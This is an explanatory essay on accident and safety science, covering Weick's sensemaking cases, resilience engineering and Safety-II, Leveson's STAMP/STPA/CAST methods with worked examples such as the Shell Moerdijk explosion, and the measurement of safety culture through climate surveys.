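The ambiguous wording made this worse. When investigators from three countries first listened to the tower recording together, hardly any of them realised that "at takeoff" meant the plane was already moving. The engineer had also phrased his warning as a question. Linguists whom Weick cites found that junior crew members often soften warnings into questions or hints, and that captains are then less likely to act on them.

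Weick also used the accident to revise Perrow's theory. According to *HRO and RE* (Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues, 2019), he argued that complexity and tight coupling can change with the situation. An airport usually has plenty of slack because planes can wait, but that afternoon the slack was quickly running out.

One cockpit recording cannot show how much stress affected the captain's attention, so Weick's account is an interpretation. He was also careless in later writing that the copilot had strongly suspected the other 747 was on the runway but had said nothing. In the transcript that the FAA reproduces, the flight engineer, not the copilot, raises that doubt aloud.

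### Mann Gulch

In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, Weick (1993) examined a forest fire that Norman Maclean had described in *Young Men and Fire*. On 5 August 1949, 15 smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute to remote fires, landed in Mann Gulch in Montana and met a ranger who had been fighting the fire alone. Their radio had smashed on landing. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, thought the thick forest nearby could become a "death trap", so he told his deputy to lead the crew across the gulch and down towards the river. He rejoined them at 5.40 p.m.

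Dodge then saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and was about 180 metres ahead. He turned the crew round and led them up a steep, grassy slope. The flames behind them were about 9 metres high and moving at 11 km an hour. He shouted at the men to drop their tools, lit a second fire in the grass in front of them, and ordered them to lie down in the burnt patch, where the main fire would have nothing left to burn. Nobody obeyed. Two men escaped through a gap in the rocks at the top and Dodge survived in the ashes, but the other 13 died.

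Weick argued that the crew lost their organisation and their understanding at the same time. Normally, the foreman walked in front and chose the route, while his deputy walked at the back, repeated the orders and checked that people understood them. While Dodge was away, the deputy had to lead, so nobody was at the back. The line spread out, and the men, who hardly knew one another, could not easily compare what they saw. Dodge's order to drop their tools then took away what made them firefighters. When he lit the second fire, he no longer had enough authority to make them trust an order that seemed insane.

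The article proposes four ways for a group to become more resilient. The first is to practise improvising, since Dodge seems to have invented the escape fire on the spot from what he knew about fuel and flames. The second is what Weick calls a *virtual role system*, in which each member keeps the whole crew's jobs in mind and can take over any of them. The third is an *attitude of wisdom*, which means doubting what you know without becoming too cautious to learn more. The fourth is *respectful interaction*, in which members report honestly, trust one another's reports and don't dismiss their own perceptions. Weick points out that the two men who escaped through the rocks had stayed together. But two survivors are very little evidence, and nobody can ask the men who died whether they tried to do the same.

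The evidence for what happened is also weak. Maclean began serious work on his book 28 years after the fire, when Dodge had long been dead. He took the two other survivors back to the gulch and found that they remembered the minutes after they reached safety better than the minutes before, which are the ones Weick's theory is about. Even the time of the deaths is uncertain. The Forest Service used a victim's watch that had stopped at 5.56, but another watch read 5.42, and a member of its inquiry had persuaded witnesses to change their testimony about the timing.

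In *Error and Blame, part 1*, Basbøll (2015) argues that Weick also misread Maclean, his only source. Weick said the crew clung to the belief that this was a "10:00 fire", one they would control by ten the next morning, and ignored signs that it was not. Basbøll answers that smokejumpers called every fire a ten o'clock fire, in line with official policy, and that in Maclean's account, after about an hour the crew no longer hoped to finish by morning. The fire crossed the gulch where they could not see it. These are good reasons to reject Weick's claim about stubborn belief, though they weaken his account of how the roles broke down less.

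Besides Mann Gulch, Weick handled at least one other story loosely. In several works he told of soldiers lost in the Alps who calmed down and found their way back with a map that turned out to show the Pyrenees. He presented it as an incident during military manoeuvres in Switzerland. Gelman and Basbøll (2013), in *To Throw Away Data*, report that he had copied it almost word for word from a poem by Miroslav Holub. Weick said he had forgotten where he read the story and had reconstructed it as best he could. Some of his defenders say its truth does not matter because he only wanted to make people think. That may be enough for a lecture, but anyone who redesigns fire-crew training because of Mann Gulch needs to know what happened there.

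### What resilience means

Resilience engineering took shape in the early 2000s around Hollnagel, Dekker and David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University. *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021) quotes an early definition of resilience as an organisation's ability to keep or regain a stable state so that it can continue to operate after a major mishap or under continuous stress. In 2015 Woods complained that people used "resilience" for four different things. The hospital examples in the table are illustrations.

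| Meaning | Example in a hospital |
|---|---|
| Rebound: returning to normal after a shock | The hospital reopens a month after a flood |
| Robustness: withstanding expected disturbances | A generator starts when the power fails |
| Graceful extensibility: stretching when events exceed the plan | Staff treat patients in corridors and offices after a train crash |
| Sustained adaptability: keeping the ability to adapt over many years | The hospital keeps spare staff and skills through budget cuts and new technology |

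Woods thought the last two meanings deserved more attention. Robustness helps only against disturbances that someone foresaw, and a hospital's recovery depends on what it could do before the shock.

He also argued that every team or machine has a limited capacity to adapt, and that it can fail abruptly as it nears the limit. A simple model of a queue shows why. Suppose one doctor treats patients who arrive at random and whose treatment times also vary randomly. If the doctor is busy 80% of the time, an average of four patients are waiting or in treatment. The average rises to nine at 90% and to 19 at 95%. Raising the doctor's workload from 80% to 85% adds fewer than two patients to the average, but raising it from 90% to 95% adds ten.

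Woods calls one form of this failure *decompensation*. A person or machine keeps compensating for a growing problem, which hides it from everyone else until the capacity to compensate runs out. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot countered the uneven thrust, which kept the crew from seeing how serious the imbalance had become. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the plane rolled over and fell more than 9 km before he regained control.

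Woods described two other patterns. Groups can work at cross-purposes. For example, a full ward may protect itself by refusing patients, which forces the emergency department to turn ambulances away. People can also stick to a plan after the conditions it suited have changed. He advised keeping some capacity in reserve, watching how quickly it is shrinking, and arranging for neighbours to help before it runs out. A fire commander does this by keeping one crew out of a burning building and calling for more as soon as that crew goes in.

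Hollnagel took a manager's point of view and wrote that a resilient organisation can *respond* to what happens, *monitor* what could soon become a problem, *learn* from experience and *anticipate* developments further ahead.

### United Airlines Flight 232

All four abilities helped on 19 July 1989, when the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst over Iowa. The fragments drained all three hydraulic systems that moved the plane's control surfaces. The designers had considered losing all three so unlikely that the crew had no procedure for it.

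Captain Alfred Haynes and his crew steered with the two engines on the wings, giving one more power than the other to turn. Dennis Fitch, a passenger who trained DC-10 pilots, offered to help, and Haynes put him in charge of the throttles. The plane kept pitching slowly up and down, and they had to correct each swing before it grew. The plane broke up as it hit the runway at Sioux City, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived. After simulator trials, the NTSB concluded that a safe landing had been practically impossible.

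United had learned from earlier accidents. Since the early 1980s it had trained captains to ask for help and junior crew members to speak up, and Haynes gave that training much of the credit. The Tenerife accident had shown the danger of crews doing neither. The local emergency services had also anticipated a similar crash, and in 1987 they rehearsed one involving a wide-body airliner, though none normally used the airport.

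Luck helped too. The sky was clear, an Air National Guard unit was on duty at the airport, and the local hospitals were changing shifts, so they had extra staff. The case shows that people can adapt to a failure nobody planned for. Researchers chose it because it ended far better than expected, so it isn't evidence of how often people can do this.

Much of this resembles collective mindfulness, and Hopkins complained that resilience engineering added little to high-reliability research. Haavik and colleagues see a real difference, because high-reliability researchers describe what is special about organisations with very few accidents, while resilience engineers look for one mechanism behind both success and failure and encourage the study of normal work.

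### Safety-II

That interest in ordinary work is the basis of Safety-II. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), a white paper written mainly for healthcare, defines *Safety-I* as having as few things as possible go wrong and *Safety-II* as having as many things as possible go right. The two definitions lead people to study different events. If something goes wrong once in 10,000 times, a Safety-I investigator studies the one failure and learns nothing from the other 9,999 cases.

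The argument is strongest where accidents are already rare. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, an aviation paper with the same title, opens by noting that airlines had their safest year on record in 2012. Traffic was still growing, so the industry had to keep improving with fewer and fewer accidents to learn from.

Hollnagel also distinguishes *work-as-imagined*, which managers and designers describe in procedures, from *work-as-done*. At the French nuclear plant that Bourrier studied, maintenance workers used the looser tolerances in their notebooks instead of those in the procedures. No procedure covers every condition, so people constantly adjust what they do to the time, tools and information they have. Hollnagel claims that these adjustments produce both success and failure. For example, skipping helicopter handovers over Iraq usually saved effort, but it also helped to cause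 the Black Hawk shootdown.

If he is right, an investigator who removes every adjustment that preceded an accident may also remove what makes the work succeed on other days. But the claim is too broad, because some causes of accidents contribute nothing to success. The crack in the DC-10's engine, for example, grew from a flaw in the metal.

### An example of FRAM

Hollnagel's *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM) is a way to study these adjustments. The analyst lists the functions a piece of work requires and describes up to six aspects of each. The KLM plane's take-off at Tenerife can serve as an example.

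| Aspect | Question | Taking off at Tenerife |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function? | Permission from the tower |
| Output | What does it produce? | A plane in the air |
| Precondition | What must be true first? | An empty runway |
| Resource | What does it use? | Fuel and a crew |
| Control | What guides or limits it? | Airline procedures, instructions from the tower |
| Time | What time limits apply? | The crew's working hours, the closing fog |

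The analyst looks at where each item comes from. The empty runway is the output of another function, in which the Pan American crew find their exit and leave. Permission is the output of a third, in which the controller talks to the KLM crew. The analyst then asks how each output varies in normal work. It may be early, late, vague or missing.

Planes are often slow to leave a runway, and on a clear day the next crew can see them and wait. Pilots and controllers also used loose phrases without harm. At Tenerife, a late exit, a vague message and a captain in a hurry coincided. Hollnagel calls this *functional resonance*, by analogy with the way small, well-timed pushes make a swing go high. The remedy is to reduce the variation that matters most. Aviation authorities later did this by reserving the word "take-off" for the clearance itself and its acknowledgement.

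FRAM shows connections that the Swiss cheese model leaves out, and analysts can use it before an accident. But in its basic form it does not estimate how likely a dangerous combination is. It also has no firm rule for when to stop adding functions, so two analysts could draw quite different diagrams of the same work. Critics make the same objection to the slices in the Swiss cheese model.

### Is Safety-I a caricature?

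Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, objects that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Engineers look for hazards while designing a system and try to remove or control them, rather than waiting for accidents and counting them. Haavik adds that Hollnagel invented the label Safety-I and that hardly anyone outside his circle uses it, so the debate has only one side.

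Leveson is right about engineers, as the fault tree shows, but Hollnagel's description fits much of safety management. The refiners who pointed to their injury rates after Texas City, for example, were judging safety by how few things went wrong. The term Safety-I therefore fairly describes a common habit in companies and hospitals, though it is misleading as a summary of what engineers do.

There is also a deeper disagreement about depending on people's ability to adapt. According to the blog post *Safe by design?* (2020), Leveson considers this dangerous because it means the designers have not controlled the hazards properly. Resilience engineers think it is unavoidable in complex systems. Leveson's *Safety-III* (2026) extends her case to healthcare, where Safety-II is popular.

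Flight 232 supports both positions. The hydraulic lines ran so close together in the tail that one burst engine disabled all three systems, a common-cause failure that a better design could have prevented. The manufacturer later added a device to keep fluid in one of the systems after similar damage, which is far more reliable than depending on a passenger with Fitch's skills. But the change came too late for the people on Flight 232. Designers should reduce the need for improvisation as far as they can, but organisations still have to prepare for what the designers missed.

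### Does studying success make anyone safer?

There is plenty of research on these ideas but little evidence that they prevent accidents. Righi, Saurin and Wachs (2015) found 237 studies of resilience engineering from 2006 to 2014, about half of them mainly about theory. Patriarca and colleagues (2020) examined more than 1,700 documents for a review of FRAM alone. In healthcare, Iflaifel and colleagues (2020) found 36 studies of resilience, most of which used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, and concluded that hospitals were not yet fully using the available tools. None of these reviews estimates how many accidents the approach prevents. A researcher can accurately describe how nurses cope with a staff shortage without showing that fewer patients come to harm.

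Supporters can reply that accidents are too rare to be a practical measure, which is one reason they wanted to study success. They would then need another measure, and success is hard to define. Haavik mentions the criticism that Safety-II turns back into Safety-I as soon as someone tries to define it. For example, a hospital that calls an operation successful when the patient suffers no avoidable harm is counting harm again.

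Success can also hide drift. Someone looking for things that went right would have found them at Alaska Airlines while the jackscrew was wearing out, and at NASA after every foam strike before the one that led to the loss of Columbia. Hollnagel and his colleagues say that Safety-II should complement the study of failure rather than replace it, and that it aims to find out how work succeeds, not just to note that it did.

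This answers part of the objection. At NASA, someone who asked how each flight had survived being hit by foam would have learned that survival depended on the size of the piece and where it hit, and that was a reason to worry. But the airline's mechanics could have described their work perfectly and still not known how thin the threads had become.

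## Can accidents be analysed as failures of control?

Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats every accident as a case of inadequate control. Control can break down in several ways, including through missing feedback, and Leveson would say that Alaska Airlines lacked feedback about its worn jackscrew. Engineers use a method based on STAMP, called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), to look for hazards in a design. Investigators use another, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), after an accident.

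### What a controller needs

STAMP assumes that safety is a property of a whole system. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* gives the example of a valve that is unsafe only when it interacts with other equipment in a particular way. Testing the valve alone can show whether it is reliable, but not whether the plant is safe.

Perrow described failures that combine in unexpected ways. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that parts can also interact dangerously when none of them has failed.

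Someone or something has to keep the system within safe limits, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. In STAMP, this person, computer program or organisation is called a *controller*. A controller needs a goal, actions that can change the process, feedback about the process's current state, and a *process model*, its picture of that state and of how the process will respond. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* had no feedback about the bow doors, so his process model was wrong.

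Controllers also control one another. A regulator sets rules for a company, the company's managers instruct the operators, and the operators run the equipment. Instructions go down through these levels and reports come back up. A manager who wrongly believes that the operators have had enough training has the same kind of problem as the captain. Leveson counts policies and shared values as forms of control too, so she does not mean that everyone should work under strict command.

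### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999 as it descended towards the planet's south polar region. The spacecraft sent no data during the descent, so nobody knows for certain what happened, but a review board worked out the most probable cause.

Sensors in the legs were meant to detect touchdown so that the computer could switch off the engines immediately. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the ground, and tests had shown that the jolt could produce a brief false signal. The software stored that signal and, because of it, shut down the engines when it began to use the touchdown data at 40 metres. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

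If the board was right, the sensors behaved as engineers knew they might, the engines responded correctly to the command, and the software met its written requirements, which did not cover the false signals. The computer's process model showed the lander on the ground while it was still in the air. A backup computer running the same program would have produced the same error. On this account no part failed, but the people who wrote the requirements still made a mistake by leaving out the false signals.

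### STPA on a train door

The engineer John Thomas developed STPA further with Leveson. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) and the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) both divide it into four steps. An automatic controller for train doors, an example from *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012), shows how the steps work.

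The first step is to name the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. A passenger could fall out of the train, be hit by a door or be trapped in an emergency. The hazards are doors that close on someone, open while the train is moving or away from a platform, or keep people from leaving in an emergency.

In the second step, the engineer draws the control structure. The controller can command the doors to open, stop opening, close or stop closing. The hazards determine what feedback the controller needs: whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, whether there is an emergency and whether someone is in the doorway.

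The third step is to test each command against four kinds of *unsafe control action*. For "open doors", the results are:

| Kind of unsafe control action | When it would be unsafe |
|---|---|
| Not given | The train has stopped in an emergency, or the doors have closed on someone |
| Given when unsafe | The train is moving, or it has stopped away from a platform and there is no emergency |
| Wrong timing or order | The command comes before the train has stopped, or too late in an emergency |
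| Wrong duration | The doors stop opening too soon for people to escape |

A controller's failure to open the doors at a routine stop is not on the list, because the engineer did not name passengers' annoyance as a loss.

In the fourth step, the engineer asks how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose the controller measures speed by counting turns of the wheels. If the brakes lock the wheels on wet rails, the train can slide while the sensor correctly registers that the wheels are not turning. The controller would then open the doors of a moving train. A broken sensor, a delayed signal, or a necessary signal that the designers left out could have the same effect.

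The engineer can turn each unsafe action into a requirement, such as "the controller must not open the doors while the train is moving". The example of the sliding train leads to a more useful requirement, that the controller must also measure speed without relying on the wheels.

Thomas admits that the first requirement is obvious, but larger systems have too many combinations to check by intuition. Even in this example, four conditions with two possible values each make 16 situations. In each situation, the engineer has to ask whether giving each of the four commands would be unsafe and whether withholding it would be. That makes 128 questions, not counting questions about timing. Thomas shows how a computer can generate these combinations, but people still have to judge which ones are dangerous.

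A computer can also use those judgements to find contradictions. If giving a command and withholding it are both unsafe in the same situation, no control program can be safe, and the engineers have to change something other than the program. A fire on a moving train could create this conflict, because passengers might fall out if the doors open and be trapped if they stay shut. One solution is to let them walk into the next carriage.

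### What a fault tree would show

A fault tree for "doors open while the train is moving" might include a broken speed sensor, a faulty door motor and a software error, and would show how often these faults would open the doors. STPA lists dangerous situations and safety requirements but doesn't estimate how often failures occur.

The fault tree would include the sliding wheels only if the engineer thought of them. In STPA, the engineer has to consider how the controller's information could be wrong, which prompts them to think of the wheels. Thomas found a similar gap in a published fault tree for a new air traffic procedure. It included the possibility that air traffic controllers would check the difference in speed between two aircraft incorrectly, but not that they would forget to check it.

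However, finding a gap in someone else's analysis is easier than avoiding gaps in your own. STPA also depends on what its users know. An engineer who has never heard that wheels can slide may not write a scenario in which they do, even when prompted.

### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

CAST applies the same ideas to past accidents. The investigator starts with the physical events and moves up the control structure, asking at each level what the controller was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed right at the time. Leveson's Moerdijk analysis relies on *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid, 2015), the Dutch Safety Board's official report.

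On 3 June 2014, operators at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands were restarting a unit after workers had replaced its catalyst, a material that speeds up a chemical reaction. They circulated liquid ethylbenzene to wet and warm the catalyst pellets, but the flows of liquid and nitrogen were sometimes too low, so some pellets stayed dry. The ethylbenzene reacted with the pellets, and the dry areas had too little liquid to carry the heat away. The reaction sped up and produced gas.

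Meanwhile, the liquid in a connected vessel rose too high, and an automatic device closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare. The device did what its designers intended, but it also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle. The reactor exploded, and the vessel exploded 20 seconds later. The pressure wave and burning pellets injured two workers, and debris landed 800 metres away.

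Leveson concludes that none of the physical controls failed until the vessels burst. That may be true of the equipment, but it is less certain for the software. The control system reset itself after the first alarm about the liquid level that night but not after the second, and the Dutch Safety Board could not explain why. Leveson says someone should examine the software closely.

The operators made decisions that look careless in hindsight, but Leveson found an understandable reason for most of them.

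| What the operators did | Why it made sense to them |
|---|---|
| Began heating after 45 minutes of circulation | Everyone believed that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst |
| Planned to heat the unit by 50°C an hour | Their instructions left out the design figure of 30°C |
| Let the nitrogen flow fall too low | Their instructions did not treat it as critical |
| Carried on despite alarms | Alarms and unstable flows were normal during a restart |
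| Did not release the pressure at the end | It rose from normal to the bursting point within about two minutes |

The unit needed new catalyst only once every three or four years, and neither the panel operator nor the team leader had ever restarted it after a catalyst change. The control system gave them little help because its designers had set it up for normal production.

Higher up, Shell had tested a new catalyst in 1999 and 2000, but mainly under production conditions. The manufacturer changed its composition in 2011. In a risk screening in 2014, Shell staff assumed that the new pellets had the same properties as the old ones and did no laboratory tests. A unit of the same design at Nanhai in China had already become hundreds of degrees hotter than the designers had thought possible, but nobody revised the assumptions at Moerdijk.

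KIVI's *Boom what happened*, a report from the Dutch engineers' society, summarises a similar explanation from a Shell safety engineer. Shell had never tested for this reaction because it considered the liquid inert. The operators, designers and safety staff therefore all had the same wrong process model. As with the crews at Halden, replacing the people on shift would probably have made little difference.

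CAST was less successful at explaining the company's decisions. Leveson had to guess at parts of Shell's safety organisation. She also left unanswered dozens of questions that would be good for an investigator to ask during an inquiry, such as why managers assigned a difficult restart to people who had never done one.

She also writes that all accidents have the same root cause, a control structure that was inadequate to prevent them. No accident could contradict this, because any accident counts as proof that control was inadequate. The case for STAMP, like the case for the Swiss cheese model, therefore depends on whether it helps people find useful things.

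### What the other methods found at Moerdijk

Leveson wrote her analysis for an exercise run by the European Commission's research service. Allford and Wood (2021) report in *Accident Analysis Benchmarking Exercise* that six of the 11 volunteer teams finished, and that the aim was to compare methods rather than choose the best one.

Leveson's colleagues on the Moerdijk team applied other methods to the same explosion. STEP arranges events on a timeline for each person or machine involved. AcciMap, which grew out of Rasmussen's work, links causes at different levels, from equipment up to government. Storybuilder records accidents in a database so that analysts can look for patterns across them.

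The team's comparison, Joint Research Centre (2018), lists few of the causes each method found. The AcciMap analyst, Frank Verschueren, complained that the official report contained little about senior managers' decisions, a lack that was also a problem for CAST. The STEP analyst did not analyse this accident in detail, and the Storybuilder analyst reported no serious gaps. The exercise therefore cannot show that CAST found causes the other methods missed.

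Leveson told the team that CAST had provided much more useful information than other methods in dozens of evaluations. Two colleagues asked for proof. One of them, Bert Wolting, accepted that CAST could give a broader analysis, but thought readers would find the diagrams from the other methods easier to understand.

### Side-by-side trials

In 2015, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner published a more controlled comparison. They had 21 students apply STPA, fault trees and *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) to a train door, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In FMEA, the analyst goes through the parts one at a time and asks how each could fail and what would follow. STPA produced more of the software safety requirements but took longer. The students' ratings of how easy the methods were to understand and use did not differ significantly. Some of the additional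 requirements may be trivial, and experienced engineers might have done better with any of the methods.

Trials on industrial systems have had mixed results. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, had analysts apply several methods to the same control system for a nuclear plant. According to Leveson, the analysts did not know that an incident had occurred at such a plant, and only STPA revealed how it had happened. Identifying a real incident is a better test than counting requirements, but this trial involved only one incident, and the analysts' skill may have mattered as much as the method. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues (2019) compared STPA with FMEA on a collision-avoidance system for cars and found that the two gave similar results.

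*The System Theoretic Accidental Analysis of A Crude Unit Refinery Fire Incident* (Thammongkol, 2014) used CAST to re-examine a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The analysis found weaknesses in how the refinery and its regulators controlled safety that the company's report had not clearly described. But a second analyst who starts from the first report should be able to add something with almost any method.

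STAMP has spread well beyond the group that developed it. Riccardo Patriarca and colleagues reviewed the research in 2022 and found uses in many industries. Wide use shows that people find the methods practical, but it doesn't show that the methods reduce accidents, and none of the comparisons described here measured accident rates.

### Time and agreement

Inexperience only partly explains the extra time that the students needed. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, says people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. According to the Moerdijk team, CAST analyses are long because they do not stop at one root cause. Some NTSB members criticised a CAST analysis of an Asiana Airlines crash in San Francisco for making so many recommendations.

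Long lists are a problem if their contents depend on who wrote them. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (Hulme and Stanton, 2024) compared CAST with AcciMap and a related method, AcciNet, using 30 expert analysts. Agreement was weak to moderate for all three methods. Different analysts agreed significantly more when they used CAST, but analysts who repeated their own work were about equally consistent with each method. CAST's structure therefore seems to help different analysts agree, but two investigators could still recommend different changes after the same accident.

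### Should engineers put probabilities on the results?

STPA can produce hundreds of scenarios without showing which are most likely. Leveson defends this by arguing that the usual calculations of likelihood, like the Swiss cheese model, assume that failures are independent, even when they involve people, software and organisations. She gives the example of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, whose blowout preventer had backup parts to seal the well. A calculation based on the reliability of those parts would have left out the commercial pressure that led people to put off replacing the preventer's batteries.

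Thomas also argues that software or a written requirement is either flawed or not, so a 10% chance of a flaw only means that the engineers do not yet know whether there is one. Thomas concludes that they should find out and fix any flaw.

Both arguments are strongest when a repair is cheap. Adding a line to the lander's software to discard old touchdown signals would have cost very little, so nobody needed to know how likely those signals were. But a railway with a limited budget may have to choose between two expensive repairs. Suppose engineers estimate that one dangerous situation will arise once a year and another, equally harmful, once in 10,000 years. Even if the first estimate is 50 times too high and the second 50 times too low, the first situation is still more frequent, arising once in 50 years rather than once in 200.

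Engineers cannot investigate every doubt at once, so not knowing whether a requirement is flawed is also a reason to use a probability. They can use STPA to look for scenarios, then estimate rates where they have good data, as they often do for valves and motors. For a new control program or an untested procedure, a precise figure would probably be a guess, so they would do better to rank the scenarios by potential harm and by how easily a design change would prevent them.

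## Can safety culture be defined and measured?

An organisation's *safety culture* is its shared assumptions and habits about safety. Leveson counts shared values among the things that can keep a system safe, and inquiries often blame accidents on a poor safety culture. Companies and regulators now try to assess safety culture, usually with a questionnaire, hoping to find weaknesses before they contribute to an accident. To do this, they need a definition that distinguishes a good culture from a bad one and a way to measure the difference in advance.

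### The reports on Chernobyl

In August 1986 Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that Chernobyl's operators had broken one rule after another. INSAG, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), found this explanation plausible. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) concluded that nuclear plants needed a "nuclear safety culture" as well as properly reviewed procedures, but did not define the term.

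Five years later, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues, "as an overriding priority", get "the attention warranted by their significance". Managers provide part of it, through clear responsibilities, training and enough staff. The rest is how individuals respond, and they should, among other things, question what they are doing, work carefully and tell others what they find.

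The difficulty is that people can misjudge how significant an issue is. The test at Chernobyl was meant to show how long a turbine could supply electricity after losing its steam. According to the IAEA, the organisers seem to have paid little attention to its dangers because they thought it was an electrical test that could not affect the reactor. They may therefore have believed they were giving safety as much attention as it warranted.

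Other definitions avoid this problem but are vaguer. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a page from the British rail safety body, says there is no universal definition and gives examples ranging from "the way we do things around here" to "a safety ethic". The first describes behaviour and the second values, so a worker who follows every rule only for fear of dismissal would fit the first but not the second.

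### Culture and climate

Researchers usually distinguish safety culture from *safety climate*, the attitudes to safety that a survey records at one moment. A new manager or a recent accident may change survey answers within weeks, while older habits continue.

The psychologist Edgar Schein divided culture into three levels: what an observer can see, the values people state, and the assumptions they take for granted. nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes his advice to look for conflicts between the first two levels and then ask what explains them. Suppose a plant's policy, displayed on posters, is that workers should stop any unsafe job, but nobody has stopped a job for years. The jobs may all have been safe, or the workers may assume that stopping one would damage their careers. A survey that asks whether workers know the policy would not show which explanation is right.

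People also disagree about whether culture is something an organisation *has* or something it *is*. If an organisation has a culture, its managers can measure and improve it, as they would a maintenance programme. The IAEA takes this approach in a later model, which World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* describes as a way for organisations to set goals and measure progress. If culture is what the organisation is, its managers are part of that culture, and their attempts to change it will reflect its assumptions.

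*Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) gives an example that supports the second view. Norway's rail administration assessed its safety culture in 2010 and worked hard to correct the weaknesses. A follow-up the next year suggested that the corrective work suffered from organisational shortcomings similar to those it was meant to remove. Rolfsen recommended that the administration first learn to manage change and understand the assumptions behind everyday practice. Managers may still be able to change things, but they might need outside help to see what they take for granted.

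Regulators face a similar difficulty. Norwegian rules require oil companies to have a "sound" culture of health, safety and environmental protection. *Regulating the Intangible* accepts that inspectors cannot enforce this requirement as they would a pressure limit, but argues that it has helped regulators and companies discuss informal habits they might otherwise have ignored.

### How a climate survey works

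The psychologist Dov Zohar published the first widely used safety climate survey in 1980. He put 40 questions to workers at 20 industrial companies in Israel and found that each company's score was related to safety inspectors' judgements of its safety programme. Workers' views of managers' attitudes to safety were among the most important parts of the score.

In a typical survey today, workers rate statements such as "My supervisor stops unsafe work even when we are behind schedule" from 1 to 5. The statements cover managers' commitment, training, safety procedures, supervisors, co-workers, the dangers of the job and pressure to work fast. Researchers average the answers. They also check whether people in the same group agree, because a climate is supposed to be shared.

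One common measure of agreement compares the variance of the answers, which shows how spread out they are, with the variance expected if people chose at random. On a five-point scale, the random variance is 2. Suppose that two crews of five answer the same question:

- Crew A answers 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. The average is 4, the variance is 0.5, and the agreement is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.
- Crew B answers 2, 3, 5, 5 and 5. The average is again 4, but the variance is 2 and the agreement is 1 − 2/2 = 0.

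Researchers often require agreement of at least 0.7 before they treat an average as the group's climate, so only Crew A would qualify. High agreement shows that the crew share an opinion, but the opinion may be wrong. For example, the people at Shell Moerdijk all wrongly believed that the liquid would not react with the catalyst.

### What the scores predict

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) is a *meta-analysis*, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. Christian and colleagues found 90 studies containing 1,744 statistical relationships and used 477 of those relationships to compare possible predictors of safety. Safe behaviour, such as wearing protective equipment and reporting hazards, was most strongly related to workers' knowledge and motivation, and almost as strongly to climate. Accidents and injuries were most strongly related to the shared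 climate of a group, although Christian and colleagues had expected that relationship to be weak.

Even the strongest of several associations can leave much unexplained. If the correlation between safety climate and injuries were −0.3, for example, differences in climate would account for only about 9% of the variation in injuries (0.3² = 0.09).

Most of the studies measured safety climate and its supposed effects at the same time, and many relied on the same workers to report both. Someone who wants to appear careful, or who likes the company, may give favourable answers to every question. The link between climate and behaviour may therefore look stronger than it is.

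It is also unclear how far a poor safety climate causes injuries and how far it results from them. Workers who have seen a colleague get hurt may conclude that managers do not care about safety. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated the two directions and found that injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than its climate predicted injuries.

Some evidence does support the usual view that a better safety climate leads to fewer injuries. Zohar (2000) surveyed 53 work groups in a metal-processing plant, then tracked their minor injuries for five months. Groups with a better climate had fewer injuries, even after he adjusted for how risky their work was. But measuring climate before injuries does not rule out other causes, such as a better supervisor who improved both the climate and the work.

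Unreported injuries complicate all these comparisons. Beus and colleagues cite an audit suggesting that workers in the United States fail to report up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses, sometimes because they fear punishment or the loss of a bonus. A climate that encourages honest reporting could therefore appear to increase injuries.

None of this is strong evidence about rare disasters. The studies covered ordinary accidents and injuries among groups as varied as hairdressers, fishermen and oil workers, and at Texas City a low injury rate coexisted with a serious danger of explosion. A direct test would need an enormous sample. If the yearly chance of a disaster were three in 10,000 at plants with a poor safety climate and one in 10,000 at the others, researchers who followed 50 plants of each kind for ten years would have about an 82% chance of seeing no disaster.

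### The survey on Snorre A

Safety culture survey results can rarely be compared with a later major accident, but this is possible for Snorre A, a Norwegian oil and gas platform. Workers' answers to a questionnaire in 2003 gave a favourable picture of its safety culture, and the platform had a major gas blow-out the following year.

According to SINTEF, the oil company Statoil had shut down a well on the platform after damage to its casing, the steel tube that lines the hole. It later decided to drill a new path from the same well so it could reuse the opening on the seabed. During this work the crew lost control of the well, and gas escaped through the damaged casing about 1,500 metres below the seabed. On the evening of 28 November 2004, workers saw the sea "boiling" with gas beneath the platform, which had 261 people on board.

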